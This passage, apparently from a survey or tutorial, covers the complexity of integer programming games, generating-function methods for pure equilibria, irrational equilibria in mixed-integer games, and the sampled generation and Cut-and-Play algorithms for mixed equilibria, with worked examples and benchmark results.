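Z's payoff contains z², but the result also holds for payoffs that are linear in each player's own variables. To remove the square, one writes z in binary, as R + Σᵢ 2ⁱyᵢ with i from 0 to r − 1, and uses linear constraints to make a new variable hᵢ equal to yᵢz. Qz² then becomes QRz + QΣᵢ 2ⁱhᵢ. The published formula omits the Q before the sum, but that Q is necessary to keep z equal to S.

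This proof replaced one in the 2017 paper, which used a different knapsack problem. Sriram Sankaranarayanan noticed that one direction of the earlier argument was incomplete. Carvalho (2019) acknowledged the gap in *A Note on the Complexity of Integer Programming Games* and published the new reduction, which the 2020 paper repeats. The proof for pure equilibria did not have this gap.

### Two small instances

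Take q = (2, 3) and r = 1, so that Q = 5 and the range contains only R and R + 1. The subset sums are 0, 2, 3 and 5. The table shows how much the contents of Z's bag can be worth at each capacity.

| Capacity z | Best contents without the filler | Best contents with the filler |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

For R = 4, the range consists of 4 and 5, and 4 is not a subset sum. Let W choose w = 4 and w₀ = 0. With z = 4, Z gets 5 × 4 × (8 − 4) = 80 from the last term and 3.5 from the bag, or 83.5 in total. With z = 5, Z gets 75 + 5 = 80. Z therefore chooses z = 4 and packs the filler with the item of size 3. W can do no better than 0, so this is an equilibrium. There is no equilibrium with w = 5, because Z would choose z = 5 and leave out the filler, and W would then want to raise w₀ without limit.

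For R = 2, the range consists of 2 and 3, and both numbers are subset sums. The table shows that Z does better without the filler at either capacity. W's payoff is therefore w₀, which has no maximum, so the game has no equilibrium.

The lack of an upper bound on w₀ is essential. If W could choose only values up to 100, the game with R = 2 would have a pure equilibrium in which W chooses w = 2 and w₀ = 100, and Z chooses z = 2 and packs the item of size 2. Requiring an unbounded w₀ to be an integer would change nothing, because W would still have no best response. Carvalho's note begins by defining strategies as the integer points of polytopes, but under that definition every player has finitely many strategies, so a mixed equilibrium always exists. The theorem requires the wider definition used in the 2020 paper.

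For pure equilibria, by contrast, the existence question stays Σ₂ᵖ-complete when every strategy set is finite, as in the blocking game.

### Finding a mixed equilibrium when strategy sets are bounded

A mixed equilibrium always exists when the strategy sets are nonempty and bounded and the payoffs are continuous, so the remaining question is how hard it is to find one. Complexity theorists describe this kind of problem with the class PPAD. The problem that defines PPAD uses a directed graph in which each node has at most one incoming and at most one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of a different one.

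An answer must exist, because a path that starts in a finite graph must end somewhere. But the graph can have 2ⁿ nodes, and the input is only a short program that computes the neighbours of any node. Following the path may therefore take exponentially many steps, and no known method always finds an answer in polynomial time.

Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding a mixed equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as this path problem. Carvalho and colleagues extend the hardness to integer programming games by rewriting the table with binary variables, as in the first section. A polynomial-time algorithm for bounded integer programming games, even one that works only for binary variables and separable payoffs, would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

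PPAD-hardness is only a lower bound. Finding an equilibrium is also NP-hard, because an integer programming game with one player is an ordinary integer optimization problem. Chen and Deng's result shows that finding strategies that are best responses to each other is hard even when each player's best response is easy to compute. In a game given by a payoff table, for example, a player finds a best response by comparing the entries in a short list.

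With three or more players, the only equilibrium may have irrational probabilities even when all payoffs are whole numbers. Duguet and colleagues cite a three-player game by Nash with this property. An algorithm that outputs fractions can only approximate such an equilibrium.

### Finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game

Congestion games always have a pure equilibrium, and best-response dynamics always reach one, but they can take exponentially many steps. Finding such an equilibrium is a problem in the class PLS (polynomial local search), where the task is to find a solution with no better neighbour. For every problem in this class, an algorithm can produce a starting solution, evaluate any solution, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none, each in polynomial time.

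Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game can be treated as local search over strategy profiles, where two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. A profile is a pure equilibrium if no neighbour improves the potential. If players can also compute best responses in polynomial time, as they can by linear programming when their constraints are totally unimodular, the problem is in PLS.

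Del Pia and colleagues showed that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for some totally unimodular congestion games, which makes it as hard as any problem in PLS. In these games, unlike the polynomial-time case in the earlier section, players may have different strategy sets. In a road network, for example, drivers may have different origins and destinations.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when each player has only two strategies, as in a game where each firm chooses one of two radio bands. If firms i and j choose the same band, interference lowers each one's payoff by wᵢⱼ. This is a congestion game with one resource for each pair of firms on each band, and a resource lowers payoffs only when both firms use it. Rosenthal's function R is the sum of wᵢⱼ over all pairs that share a band. Finding an assignment in which no firm gains by switching is PLS-complete.

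If the costs are whole numbers, every improving switch lowers R by at least 1. With 50 firms there are 1,225 pairs, so if no cost exceeds 999, best responses stop after at most about 1.2 million switches. With 100-digit costs, this bound is far too large to be useful. Hard instances of this game therefore need costs with many digits.

### What the results imply in practice

Complexity results describe how worst-case difficulty grows with size across a class of games. They do not show that any particular game is hard, and they give no minimum running time. Integer programming is NP-hard, yet solvers routinely handle large integer programs, so a game that requires solving a few dozen of them may be manageable in practice.

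Because the existence question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, no integer program of polynomial size can express it in general unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, as Carvalho and colleagues note in their tutorial. If one could always build such a program in polynomial time, the question would be in NP. An algorithm for general games must therefore use a program that may be exponentially large, or solve a sequence of programs with no polynomial limit on its length. The same limit applies to solvers for logical formulas, but de Haan and Szeider, in *Parameterized Complexity Classes Beyond Para-NP*, describe cases where the structure of the instance allows an efficient translation.

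In games, a known potential function is one such structure. If the potential has a compact formula, optimizing it over all players' variables at once gives a pure equilibrium. This optimization problem may be NP-hard, but it does not have the second quantifier.

Small numbers can also make these problems easier. Eggermont and Woeginger list all subset sums of n integers in a number of steps proportional to n times the integers' total. That is about a million steps for 100 integers that add up to 10,000, so the hard instances of Subset-Sum-Interval need very large numbers. For the same reason, a knapsack player's best response is easy to compute when the weights are small.

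Sugishita and Carvalho show that leader–follower problems with integer variables remain Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. With such coefficients and a fixed number of follower constraints, the problem becomes NP-complete. It also becomes NP-complete if the number of follower variables is fixed, but fixing the number of leader variables leaves it Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty thus depends heavily on how hard it is to verify the follower's response. Similarly, in simultaneous games, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is in NP if every best response can be computed in polynomial time and pure profiles have short descriptions.

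Solver performance also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues observe that exact methods for pure equilibria typically handle only a few players, whereas their random-restart search found an equilibrium in a game among 84 counties. Confirming an equilibrium requires solving only one integer program per player, but proving that a game has none requires ruling out every profile.

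## Games that can be solved exactly

Deciding whether an integer programming game has a pure equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, but Köppe and colleagues identified a class of these games whose pure equilibria can all be found in polynomial time. The total number of variables in this class is fixed, although each variable may have a huge range of values. Their method represents sets of profiles by short algebraic formulas called rational generating functions.

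All variables must be integers. If some are continuous, a game may have only irrational equilibria. A classification from June 2026 shows in which mixed-integer games this can happen.

### Storing a set of integers as a fraction

The generating function of a set of integers is the sum of xᵐ over all m in the set. For the integers from 0 to n, it is

1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ = (1 − xⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − x).

If n is a billion, the left side has more than a billion terms, but the right side fits on one line. Barvinok and Woods (2002), in *Short rational generating functions for lattice point problems*, use this example and note that the fraction takes only about log n bits to write. Setting x = 1 on the left counts the elements of the set. On the right it gives 0/0, but the limit as x approaches 1 is n + 1, the same count.

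Points with several coordinates need one variable per coordinate, so (3,5) becomes x³y⁵. The generating function of a rectangle of integer points is the product of the fractions for its two sides.

For other polytopes, we add up one formula per corner. The interval from 0 to n has corners at 0 and n. Starting at 0 and moving right gives 0, 1, 2, …, with the formula 1/(1 − x). Starting at n and moving left gives n, n − 1, n − 2, …, with the formula xⁿ/(1 − x⁻¹), which equals −xⁿ⁺¹/(1 − x). The two formulas add up to the fraction above. By Brion's theorem, the same method works in any dimension, with the cone at each corner in place of the ray. *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009) describes Barvinok's algorithm, which breaks each cone into simpler ones, adding some and subtracting others, until each can be described by a single fraction. This takes polynomial time when the dimension is fixed.

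Given short formulas for two finite sets, one can compute formulas for their union, intersection and difference without listing any points. Barvinok and Woods added projection to these operations, which drops some coordinates from every integer point of a polytope. Simply setting y = 1 in the formula can count a projected point more than once. For example, if the set contains (2,1) and (2,4), their terms become 2x², but the projection should count 2 only once.

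### From profiles to equilibria

Köppe and colleagues consider integer payoffs of the form

max(f₁, f₂, …) − max(g₁, g₂, …),

where every f and g is a linear function of the profile, possibly plus a constant, with integer coefficients. They call the f's convex pieces and the g's concave pieces. Suppose, for example, that two players choose integers s and t from 0 to n, and each receives n − |s − t|, so both want to match. This payoff equals n − max(s − t, t − s), which has one convex piece and two concave ones.

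The method finds the equilibria by removing every profile from which some player can gain. In slightly simplified form, it has five steps:

1. Divide the profiles into regions according to which convex piece is largest for each player. Within a region, every payoff is concave.
2. Attach a record to each profile for each player. A record is any integer from 0 up to the player's payoff, after adding a constant to make all payoffs nonnegative. In each region, the profiles with their records are the integer points of a polytope, because each concave piece gives one linear upper limit on the record. Encode all of these points as a generating function.
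3. For each player, encode all combinations of a profile, its records and an alternative strategy that would give the player at least 1 more than their record.
4. Project out the alternative strategy. This leaves the profiles and records that the player can improve on.
5. Subtract these sets from the set in step 2, then drop the records.

Step 5 removes any point where a record is below the player's actual payoff, because the player's current strategy beats that record. The remaining points are the pure equilibria, where every record equals the actual payoff.

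The records are needed because the condition "the alternative beats the current payoff" may not describe a polytope. In the matching game, player 1 can gain when s is above or below t, but not when they are equal. Comparing the alternative with a record avoids this problem.

Take n = 2. At (0,2), both payoffs are 0, and player 1 can beat a record of 0 by choosing 1 or 2. At (1,1), the actual payoff of 2 beats records of 0 and 1, but nothing beats a record of 2. The profiles that remain are (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). For general n, the result is

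1 + xy + x²y² + … + xⁿyⁿ = (1 − xⁿ⁺¹yⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − xy).

With n equal to a million, the game has over a trillion profiles and 1,000,001 pure equilibria, and the formula is no more complicated.

In step 3, the 2008 text by Köppe and colleagues also requires that, after a deviation, each rival's payoff must still be at least its record. Taken literally, this blocks deviations that hurt a rival. In the two-item example, B could not leave an item that A also holds, because A's payoff would fall from 2 to 1. The method would then report an equilibrium in a game that has none. Applying the condition only to the deviating player, as above, corrects the error and keeps the running time polynomial.

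### What must be fixed and what the formula gives

The method runs in polynomial time if the total number of variables and the number of convex pieces in each payoff are fixed. Fixing the number of variables also limits the number of players, since each player controls at least one. The number of concave pieces and the size of the coefficients can grow with the input, so a player may have exponentially many strategies.

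In the Cournot model with fixed costs described earlier, the term max{−F, −Fs} has two convex pieces. A firm with d products therefore has up to 2ᵈ convex pieces, a constant when d is fixed. Concave revenues and convex production costs add only concave pieces.

Köppe and colleagues assume that a firm's revenue is a concave function of all firms' outputs together. This assumption fails even when the price falls linearly with output. Suppose the price is 10 − x − x′, where x is the firm's output and x′ is its rivals' total output. The firm earns 0 at (0,4) and 16 at (2,0), but 7 at the midpoint (1,2), below the average of 8. Subtracting x′²/4 from the revenue gives 10x − (x + x′/2)², which is concave, and leaves the firm's best responses unchanged because the firm does not control x′. One must still replace the square with linear pieces, and an exact replacement needs more pieces as the range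 of outputs grows.

The formula for the set of equilibria makes it possible to answer several questions in polynomial time. Taking the limit as its variables approach 1 gives the number of pure equilibria, which shows whether one exists and whether it is unique. The formula can also be used to find a single equilibrium, or to list them all with polynomial time between consecutive equilibria. Intersecting the set with the profiles in which a player uses a particular strategy shows whether that strategy occurs in any pure equilibrium.

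Similar constructions find the equilibria that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other profile makes one player better off without making another worse off. They also find the equilibria with the highest and lowest total payoffs. Another construction computes the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a given player when everyone uses pure strategies. With mixed strategies, this payoff is NP-hard even to approximate in three-player games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. Köppe and colleagues also extend the method to a leader who moves before several competing followers, assuming the leader can choose among the followers' equilibria.

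### Why the method has seen little use

Many standard test games have many binary variables. For example, a two-player knapsack game with 30 items has 60. Fixing the number of binary variables also fixes the number of profiles, so one could check them all. Köppe and colleagues similarly note that each strategy in a payoff table needs its own variable, so their result covers only tables of a fixed size. The method is useful mainly for games with a few variables that each have a wide range.

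Even for these games, the running time grows very quickly with the number of variables, d. Barvinok and Woods estimate that the number of factors in each denominator grows roughly as d raised to a multiple of d.

Projection is especially slow. To drop one coordinate, the algorithm must keep exactly one point from each group of points that differ only in that coordinate. If the values are 3, 4 and 5, it can shift them up by 1 and subtract the shifted set, which leaves only 3. But an earlier projection may have left gaps in the values. If they are 2, 5 and 6, subtracting the set shifted by 1 leaves both 2 and 5, and removing the 5 requires a shift of 3. Each subtraction can add factors to the denominators, and the time a subtraction takes grows exponentially with the number of factors.

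Köppe, Verdoolaege and Woods reported the first working version of the projection algorithm, which researchers had often called "unimplementable", in *An Implementation of the Barvinok–Woods Integer Projection Algorithm*. They tested it on five small problems, each of which dropped two variables and kept at most two. The runs took between 0.09 and 797 seconds, and a better bound on the size of gaps cut the longest time to 18 seconds. A game with two players and two variables each would also require dropping two variables for each player's deviations, but it would keep six: four strategy variables and two records.

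In 2020, Carvalho and colleagues described the available implementations of the generating-function approach as still preliminary. A year later, Dragotto and Scatamacchia wrote that there was no computational evidence that the approach was effective. None of the six algorithms that Carvalho and colleagues analyze in their 2023 tutorial uses generating functions, and neither do the methods in the October 2026 literature review by Hao and colleagues.

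### Which mixed-integer games have rational equilibria

Duguet and colleagues (June 2026) study games in which each player minimizes a cost subject to linear constraints. The cost may contain linear terms, products of the player's own variables with rivals' variables, and quadratic terms in the player's own variables. The table shows whether a game with rational data and a pure equilibrium must have a rational pure equilibrium.

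| | No shared constraints | Shared constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost linear in own variables** | Yes | Not always |
| **Cost quadratic in own variables** | Not always | Not always |

Irrational equilibria arise here from combining integer variables with several players. If all variables are continuous and each player's cost is convex in their own variables, a rational equilibrium exists whenever any equilibrium does. The same is true of a one-player mixed-integer problem with a convex cost.

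Quadratic terms can make an equilibrium irrational, as a small example shows. Suppose a firm chooses a binary z, which is 1 if its plant is open, and an output y with 0 ≤ y ≤ 10z. A rival chooses w from 0 to 10. If the firm's cost is 5z − wy, an open plant should produce 10, so opening is worthwhile when 10w ≥ 5, or w ≥ ½. If the cost is 2z + y² − wy, the best output for an open plant is w/2, which lowers the cost by w²/4. Opening is then worthwhile when w²/4 ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2√2. If the other players' incentives require w to equal 2√2, the equilibrium is irrational.

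### The proof for linear costs

Suppose that costs are linear in each player's own variables and that there are no shared constraints. The proof fixes the integer part of every player's strategy. The continuous parts must then satisfy two conditions for the profile to be an equilibrium.

One condition is that no player can gain by changing only their continuous variables. Each player's problem is then a linear program, and its optimality conditions are linear equations, linear inequalities and a finite number of either-or choices. For example, either a constraint holds with equality or its multiplier, which measures the value of relaxing it, is zero. Each combination of choices gives a polyhedron with rational data, so the solutions form a finite union of such polyhedra.

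The other condition is that no player can gain by switching to a different integer part and the best continuous part for it. For each integer part, the player solves a linear program, and some corner of its feasible region is optimal. Without shared constraints, the corners do not depend on the rivals' choices, and the cost at each corner is an affine function of the rivals' continuous variables. The best cost is the minimum of these functions. Comparing the best costs for two integer parts therefore gives another finite union of polyhedra with rational data.

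The profiles that satisfy both conditions form a union of intersections of these polyhedra. If an equilibrium exists, at least one intersection is nonempty. This intersection has a corner because the variables are nonnegative in the proof's formulation of the game. The corner is rational because it solves linear equations with rational coefficients. Together, the corner and the fixed integer parts form a rational equilibrium.

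The theorem allows unbounded integer variables, but the published proof compares only a finite number of integer parts. Convex hulls can be used to close this gap because, under rational linear constraints, the hull of a player's strategies is a polyhedron described by finitely many corners and unbounded directions, so a finite number of linear comparisons is enough.

If the integer variables are bounded, the proof also gives a finite algorithm. It tries the combinations of integer parts one at a time, solving the corresponding linear systems, until it finds an equilibrium or has ruled out every combination. Exact computation is therefore possible, but it may be far too slow when there are many combinations.

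### A game with only an irrational equilibrium

In the three-player game by Duguet and colleagues mentioned earlier, the players each choose a real number yᵢ and a binary zᵢ, and minimize these costs:

Player 1: y₁² − y₃y₁ + y₃z₁ + (1 − 8z₃)z₁, with −5z₁ ≤ y₁ ≤ 5z₁

Player 2: y₂² − y₃y₂ + y₃z₂ + (1 + 30z₃)z₂, with −5z₂ ≤ y₂ ≤ 5z₂

Player 3: (z₁ − z₂ − ½)z₃, with −5 ≤ y₃ ≤ 4

Players 1 and 2 can each either stay out by choosing z = 0, which forces y = 0 and gives a cost of zero, or enter by choosing z = 1. Player 3's cost does not depend on y₃.

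Suppose first that z₃ = 1. Player 1 can enter with y₁ = 0 at a cost of y₃ − 7, which is at most −3, so player 1 enters. Player 2's lowest cost of entering is 31 + y₃ − y₃²/4, which is positive for every allowed y₃, so player 2 stays out. Player 3's cost is then ½, and switching to z₃ = 0 would lower it to 0. So no equilibrium has z₃ = 1.

Now suppose that z₃ = 0. Player 3 is content with this only if z₁ − z₂ is at least ½, so player 1 must enter and player 2 must stay out. But players 1 and 2 now face the same problem. Entering costs y² − y₃y + y₃ + 1, which is lowest at y = y₃/2, where it equals

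1 + y₃ − y₃²/4.

Player 1 enters only if this is at most 0, and player 2 stays out only if it is at least 0. It must therefore be 0, so y₃ = 2 − 2√2 or y₃ = 2 + 2√2. The second value is about 4.83, which is above player 3's limit of 4, so y₃ = 2 − 2√2 ≈ −0.83.

The only equilibrium is therefore y₁ = 1 − √2, z₁ = 1, y₂ = z₂ = 0, y₃ = 2 − 2√2 and z₃ = 0. Player 3 has no reason to change y₃, and players 1 and 2 are indifferent between entering and staying out.

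Shared constraints can have the same effect when costs are linear in each player's own variables. In another three-player game by Duguet and colleagues, players 1 and 2 must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and player 3's binary choice ensures that both enter in any equilibrium. Each then takes all the capacity the other leaves. Substituting y₁ = 1 − y₂ into player 1's cost gives 2y₂² − y₂ − 1/5, which is quadratic even though the cost was linear in y₁. Player 1 enters only if y₂ is at most (1 + √2.6)/4, and player 2 enters only if y₁ is at most (3 − √2.6)/4. These limits add up to 1, so the only equilibrium has both players at their limits, with y₁ ≈ 0.347 and y₂ ≈ 0.653.

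### What irrational equilibria mean for algorithms

An algorithm that visits only rational points can never reach the equilibrium in either of these games. Methods that solve a sequence of linear programs with rational data and examine the corners are algorithms of this kind. Even if such a method rejects every point it visits, this does not prove that no equilibrium exists, and a cutting-plane method may keep adding cuts forever.

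No finite algorithm that must output fractions can solve these classes of games in general. Duguet and colleagues conclude that no finite algorithm can solve them at all, but a computer can store 2 − 2√2 exactly as the smaller root of y² − 4y − 4 = 0. If the integer variables are bounded, general methods for polynomial equations and inequalities can in principle find an exact equilibrium or prove that none exists, but they are usually far too slow.

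In practice, solvers accept small errors. If the first game's y₃ is rounded to −0.83 and player 1 chooses y₁ = −0.415, only player 2 can gain, and entering would lower their cost by about 0.002. Using more decimal places makes the possible gain arbitrarily small. But a small possible gain does not, in general, guarantee that a profile is close to an exact equilibrium. Duguet and colleagues know of no earlier work on finite algorithms that compute a point within a chosen distance of an irrational equilibrium.

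## Computing mixed equilibria

A game with bounded strategy sets and continuous payoffs always has a mixed equilibrium, but the players may have far too many strategies to list. Two kinds of algorithm avoid listing them all. The sampled generation method solves a finite game in which each player has only a few of their strategies, and adds a strategy whenever a player would gain by using it. Cut-and-Play solves a relaxed game that also allows some infeasible strategies, and cuts away points that no mixture of feasible strategies can produce.

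### The sampled generation method

Carvalho and colleagues introduced this method in their 2020 paper. It builds up a sampled game, which is a finite game that keeps only a short list of each player's strategies:

1. Choose one feasible strategy for each player.
2. Find a mixed equilibrium of the sampled game.
3. For each player in turn, solve an integer program to find a best response to the rivals' mixed strategies, searching the player's full strategy set.
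4. If no player can gain more than ε, stop. Otherwise, add one player's better strategy to the sample and return to step 2.

A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating from it, where ε is zero or a small positive tolerance. When ε = 0, the profile is an exact equilibrium.

The table shows a run on the two-item example that starts with both players holding item 1.

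| Round | A's sample | B's sample | Equilibrium of the sampled game | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item 1 | Item 1 | Both take item 1 | B gains 1 with item 2 |
| 2 | Item 1 | Items 1 and 2 | A takes item 1, B takes item 2 | A gains 1 with item 2 |
| 3 | Items 1 and 2 | Items 1 and 2 | Each item with probability ½ | None |

The method adds two strategies and stops at the game's only equilibrium. The sample never includes the strategy of taking nothing, but the final check still covers it because the integer program in step 3 searches every feasible strategy.

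Duguet and colleagues compare the method to column generation, a technique for linear programs with too many variables to write down. A solver starts with a few variables and adds others only when they would improve the solution.

Step 3 is often no harder than an ordinary best-response problem. In a knapsack game, a player's expected payoff depends only on how likely each rival is to take each item, so the check is a single knapsack problem. Before the last round, the solver can return any strategy that gains more than ε, not necessarily the best one. But the method can stop only when the solver has proved that no strategy gains more than ε.

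### Support enumeration

For step 2, Carvalho and colleagues use a search method by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham. It guesses each player's support, meaning the strategies that the player uses with positive probability, and then looks for probabilities that satisfy three conditions:

- Each player's probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1.
- All the strategies in a player's support earn that player the same expected payoff.
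- No other strategy in the player's sample earns more.

With two players, these conditions are linear, so a linear programming solver can find suitable probabilities or show that there are none. They are also linear with more players if each payoff is a sum of pairwise interactions, as in knapsack games. Otherwise they contain products of different rivals' probabilities and are much harder to solve.

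In round 3 of the example, the search first tries supports with one strategy per player. All four pairs fail because, in each, one player would gain by switching. The search then tries both items for both players, and the conditions give probabilities of ½.

The search can skip many guesses by ruling out conditionally dominated strategies. A strategy is conditionally dominated if another strategy earns the player strictly more against every combination of strategies in the rivals' guessed supports. For example, if the guess is that B always takes item 1, then A earns 2 from item 1 and 1 from item 2, so A's support cannot include item 2.

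Even so, the number of guesses grows quickly. Two players with 15 sampled strategies each have about 155 million pairs of supports of equal size. The search starts with small supports and, for two players, with supports of equal size, so it often finishes early. Carvalho and colleagues also use the equilibrium of the previous sampled game to order the guesses, since adding one strategy usually changes the equilibrium only a little.

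### Why the method stops

If all variables are bounded integers, the method finds an exact equilibrium. A strategy already in the sample cannot be a profitable deviation from an equilibrium of the sampled game, so each round either ends the search or adds a new strategy. Each player has finitely many strategies, so in the worst case the sampled game grows into the full game.

With continuous variables, the method may never reach an exact equilibrium. In a bounded version of an example by Carvalho and colleagues, two players each choose a number from 0 to 10. A player who chooses x against a rival's x′ receives −x² + xx′. The best response is x′/2, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players start at 10, the method adds 5 for one player, 2.5 for the other, then 1.25, and so on, approaching 0 but never reaching it. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the method stops after adding 14 strategies.

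The termination theorem for such games requires bounded strategy sets and Lipschitz payoffs, meaning that there is a constant L such that moving a player's strategy by a distance d changes that player's payoff by at most Ld. Linear payoffs satisfy this condition, as do quadratic payoffs on bounded sets.

Suppose a player can gain more than ε by switching to a new strategy. Switching to a sampled strategy would gain nothing, so the new strategy must be more than ε/L away from every strategy in that player's sample. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the method eventually stops at an ε-equilibrium.

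In the example, L = 20. With ε = 0.1, new strategies must be more than 0.005 away from the old ones, so each player can have at most 2,000 of them. The method actually stops after adding six. The bound grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it guarantees that the method stops but gives little indication of how long it takes.

### The starting point can decide the outcome

When a game has several equilibria, the one the method finds can depend on where it starts and which player it checks first. In an instance from Carvalho and colleagues, two firms face a price of 15 minus total output, and each pays a fixed cost of 15 if it produces anything. Suppose both start by producing 7.5, the best output for a firm with no rival. Each firm's best response to the other is then to stay out, so the firm that the method checks first leaves the market and the search ends with the other producing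 alone.

Carvalho and colleagues list only these two pure equilibria, but there is a third, in which both firms produce 5. Each firm then earns 25 before the fixed cost and 10 after it. The method stops immediately if it starts there.

The order in which the method checks players also affects its speed. With a fixed order, the method tends to settle the game between players 1 and 2 before it considers player 3. Carvalho and colleagues therefore first check the player who has gone longest without a new strategy.

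### The depth-first variant

Carvalho and colleagues also developed a version that enumerates fewer supports. After adding a strategy s, it looks only for equilibria that use s.

This excludes no equilibrium of the larger game if the previous sampled game had only one equilibrium. An equilibrium of the larger game that did not use s would also be an equilibrium of the previous game, and therefore its only one. But a player gains by switching from that equilibrium to s, so it cannot be an equilibrium of the larger game.

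If the previous sampled game had several equilibria, the larger game may have none that uses s. The algorithm then backtracks to the previous game and looks for a different equilibrium. Carvalho and colleagues prove that this variant stops under the same conditions as the basic method, provided the first sampled game has a unique equilibrium, which it does if it starts with one strategy per player.

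With 15 strategies per player, requiring the newest strategy halves the number of equal-size support pairs, from about 155 million to 78 million.

### Tests of the sampled generation method

Carvalho and colleagues tested both versions on 70 knapsack games, with values, weights and interaction terms drawn at random from the integers between −100 and 100. Each version solved 65 of them within the one-hour limit per game. The table leaves out the ten easiest games, which had two players and 20 items. Its times are averages over the solved games.

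| Players | Items | Games solved | Basic version | Depth-first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 of 10 | 3.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 2 | 80 | 9 of 10 | 11.8 s | 5.7 s |
| 2 | 100 | 8 of 10 | 55.4 s | 182.8 s |
| 3 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 s | 3.3 s |
| 3 | 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 40 | 8 of 10 | 4.7 s | 2.2 s |

The depth-first version was usually about twice as fast as the basic version, and it never had to backtrack. The exception, at 100 items, was due to one game that took the depth-first version 1,297 seconds and the basic version 143. The two versions found different equilibria of one of its sampled games and then followed different paths. On the other seven solved games, the depth-first version averaged 24 seconds and the basic version 43.

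A player with 100 items can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, but in the solved games of this size, the final samples contained only about ten strategies per player. All equilibria in the solved two-player games with 80 or 100 items were mixed, with four to eight strategies in each support. These supports were so small that the theoretical limit on their size, roughly the number of items, never shortened the search.

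Listing every strategy works much worse than the depth-first version. In 20 games with ten items, two or three players and at most 1,024 strategies per player, support enumeration on the full list failed to solve seven games within an hour. The depth-first version solved each of the 20 in under 0.1 seconds.

The kidney exchange tests used 149 games with 20, 40 or 80 patient–donor pairs, split evenly between two countries, and allowed cycles of up to three pairs. The method found a pure equilibrium in every game, taking less than a second on average at each size. On average, these equilibria achieved 89% to 92% of the maximum number of transplants.

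That result partly reflects how Carvalho and colleagues set up the search. They started from the joint plan that each country would choose if it controlled both countries, and they excluded any plan to which a country could add another cycle. This rules out some of the poor equilibria described earlier but creates no false ones, because adding a cycle never lowers a country's payoff.

The sampled generation method found a pure equilibrium with ε = 10⁻⁶ in all 80 lot-sizing games tested, which had two or three firms, 10 to 100 periods, and no capacity limits or storage costs. On the hardest group, the basic version took an average of 1.3 seconds and the depth-first version 1.6, while maximizing the potential function took 0.07 seconds. Maximizing a known potential is therefore likely to be faster, but the sampled generation method can reach other equilibria from different starting points.

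### A shortcut through correlated equilibria

The sampled generation method can also search for a correlated equilibrium, in which a third party recommends a strategy to each player. The equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities of the sampled profiles, so one linear program solves step 2 without guessing supports. Step 3 must then check whether a player has a better strategy after each recommendation they might receive.

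This was much faster on two-player knapsack games. Carvalho and colleagues found a correlated equilibrium in all 40 games, and none took more than nine seconds. From each one, they could compute a mixed equilibrium that had the same payoffs and used only recommended strategies. The 40 games include the three that neither standard version had solved in an hour, so the main obstacle in those three was the support search rather than the number of strategies the method had to sample.

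The shortcut is less reliable with three players. It produced a correlated equilibrium in 29 of 30 games, but derived a mixed equilibrium from only 18 of these. In the largest kidney exchange games it was also slower, averaging 5.2 seconds instead of about one, because each check required solving more best-response problems.

### Listing every equilibrium

The sampled generation method stops at the first equilibrium it finds. In *Equilibrium identification and selection in finite games*, Crönert and Minner extend it to list all equilibria of a game and estimate which is most likely.

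One of their examples shows that the original method can miss equilibria. Two players each choose one of two technologies, and both receive 0 unless they choose the same one. If they match, one player receives 1 from technology 1 and 10 from technology 2, while the other receives 10 from technology 1 and 1 from technology 2. The game has three equilibria: both choose technology 1, both choose technology 2, or, in the mixed equilibrium, each chooses the technology they prefer with probability 10/11. If the sampled generation method starts with both players at technology 1, it stops immediately without finding the other two.

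The exhaustive version has two subproblems and a master problem, which is a mixed-integer program that finds equilibria of the current sample. One subproblem looks for best responses, as before, and the other looks for further strategies that could be part of an equilibrium not yet found, as Crönert and Minner describe. All variables must be bounded integers, but Carvalho and colleagues list no restriction on the form of the payoffs in their tutorial.

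Computing all the equilibria can take much longer. In 30 three-player knapsack games with 10 to 40 items, the original method took at most 7.6 seconds and the exhaustive version at most 55.5 seconds. Six of these games had two equilibria and the rest had one.

Crönert and Minner also tested a lot-sizing game in which firms choose only the periods when they produce. Formulas then set the quantities, so the game has no continuous decisions. This changes the game slightly, because rivals' quantities adjust when one firm changes its production periods. With three firms and 50 periods, the original method averaged 5.1 seconds, while the exhaustive version averaged about 30 minutes and took almost four and a half hours in the slowest case. These games averaged 9.7 equilibria, and one had 70.

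### Cut-and-Play

Cut-and-Play uses the convex-hull theorem, by which the pure equilibria of the convexified game correspond to the mixed equilibria of the original when each payoff is linear in the player's own variables. To avoid describing the hulls in full, the algorithm starts with larger sets and shrinks them only where necessary. For a game with bounded strategy sets, *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* gives these steps:

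1. Replace each player's strategy set with its continuous relaxation.
2. Find a pure equilibrium of the relaxed game.
3. Test whether each player's point lies in the convex hull of that player's feasible strategies.
4. If every point does, write each one as a weighted average of feasible strategies, use the weights as probabilities, and stop. Otherwise, add an inequality that removes a point outside its hull, and return to step 2.

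Step 2 is a complementarity problem, a system of conditions in which at least one of two nonnegative quantities must be zero. In the relaxed two-item example, A maximizes (1 + y₁)x₁ + (1 + y₂)x₂ with 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. Let μ ≥ 0 be the price of one unit of weight. A's choice is optimal if some μ satisfies two conditions:

- For each item i, the cost 2μ is at least the value 1 + yᵢ, and the two are equal if A takes any of the item.
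- The price μ is zero unless A uses the whole weight limit.

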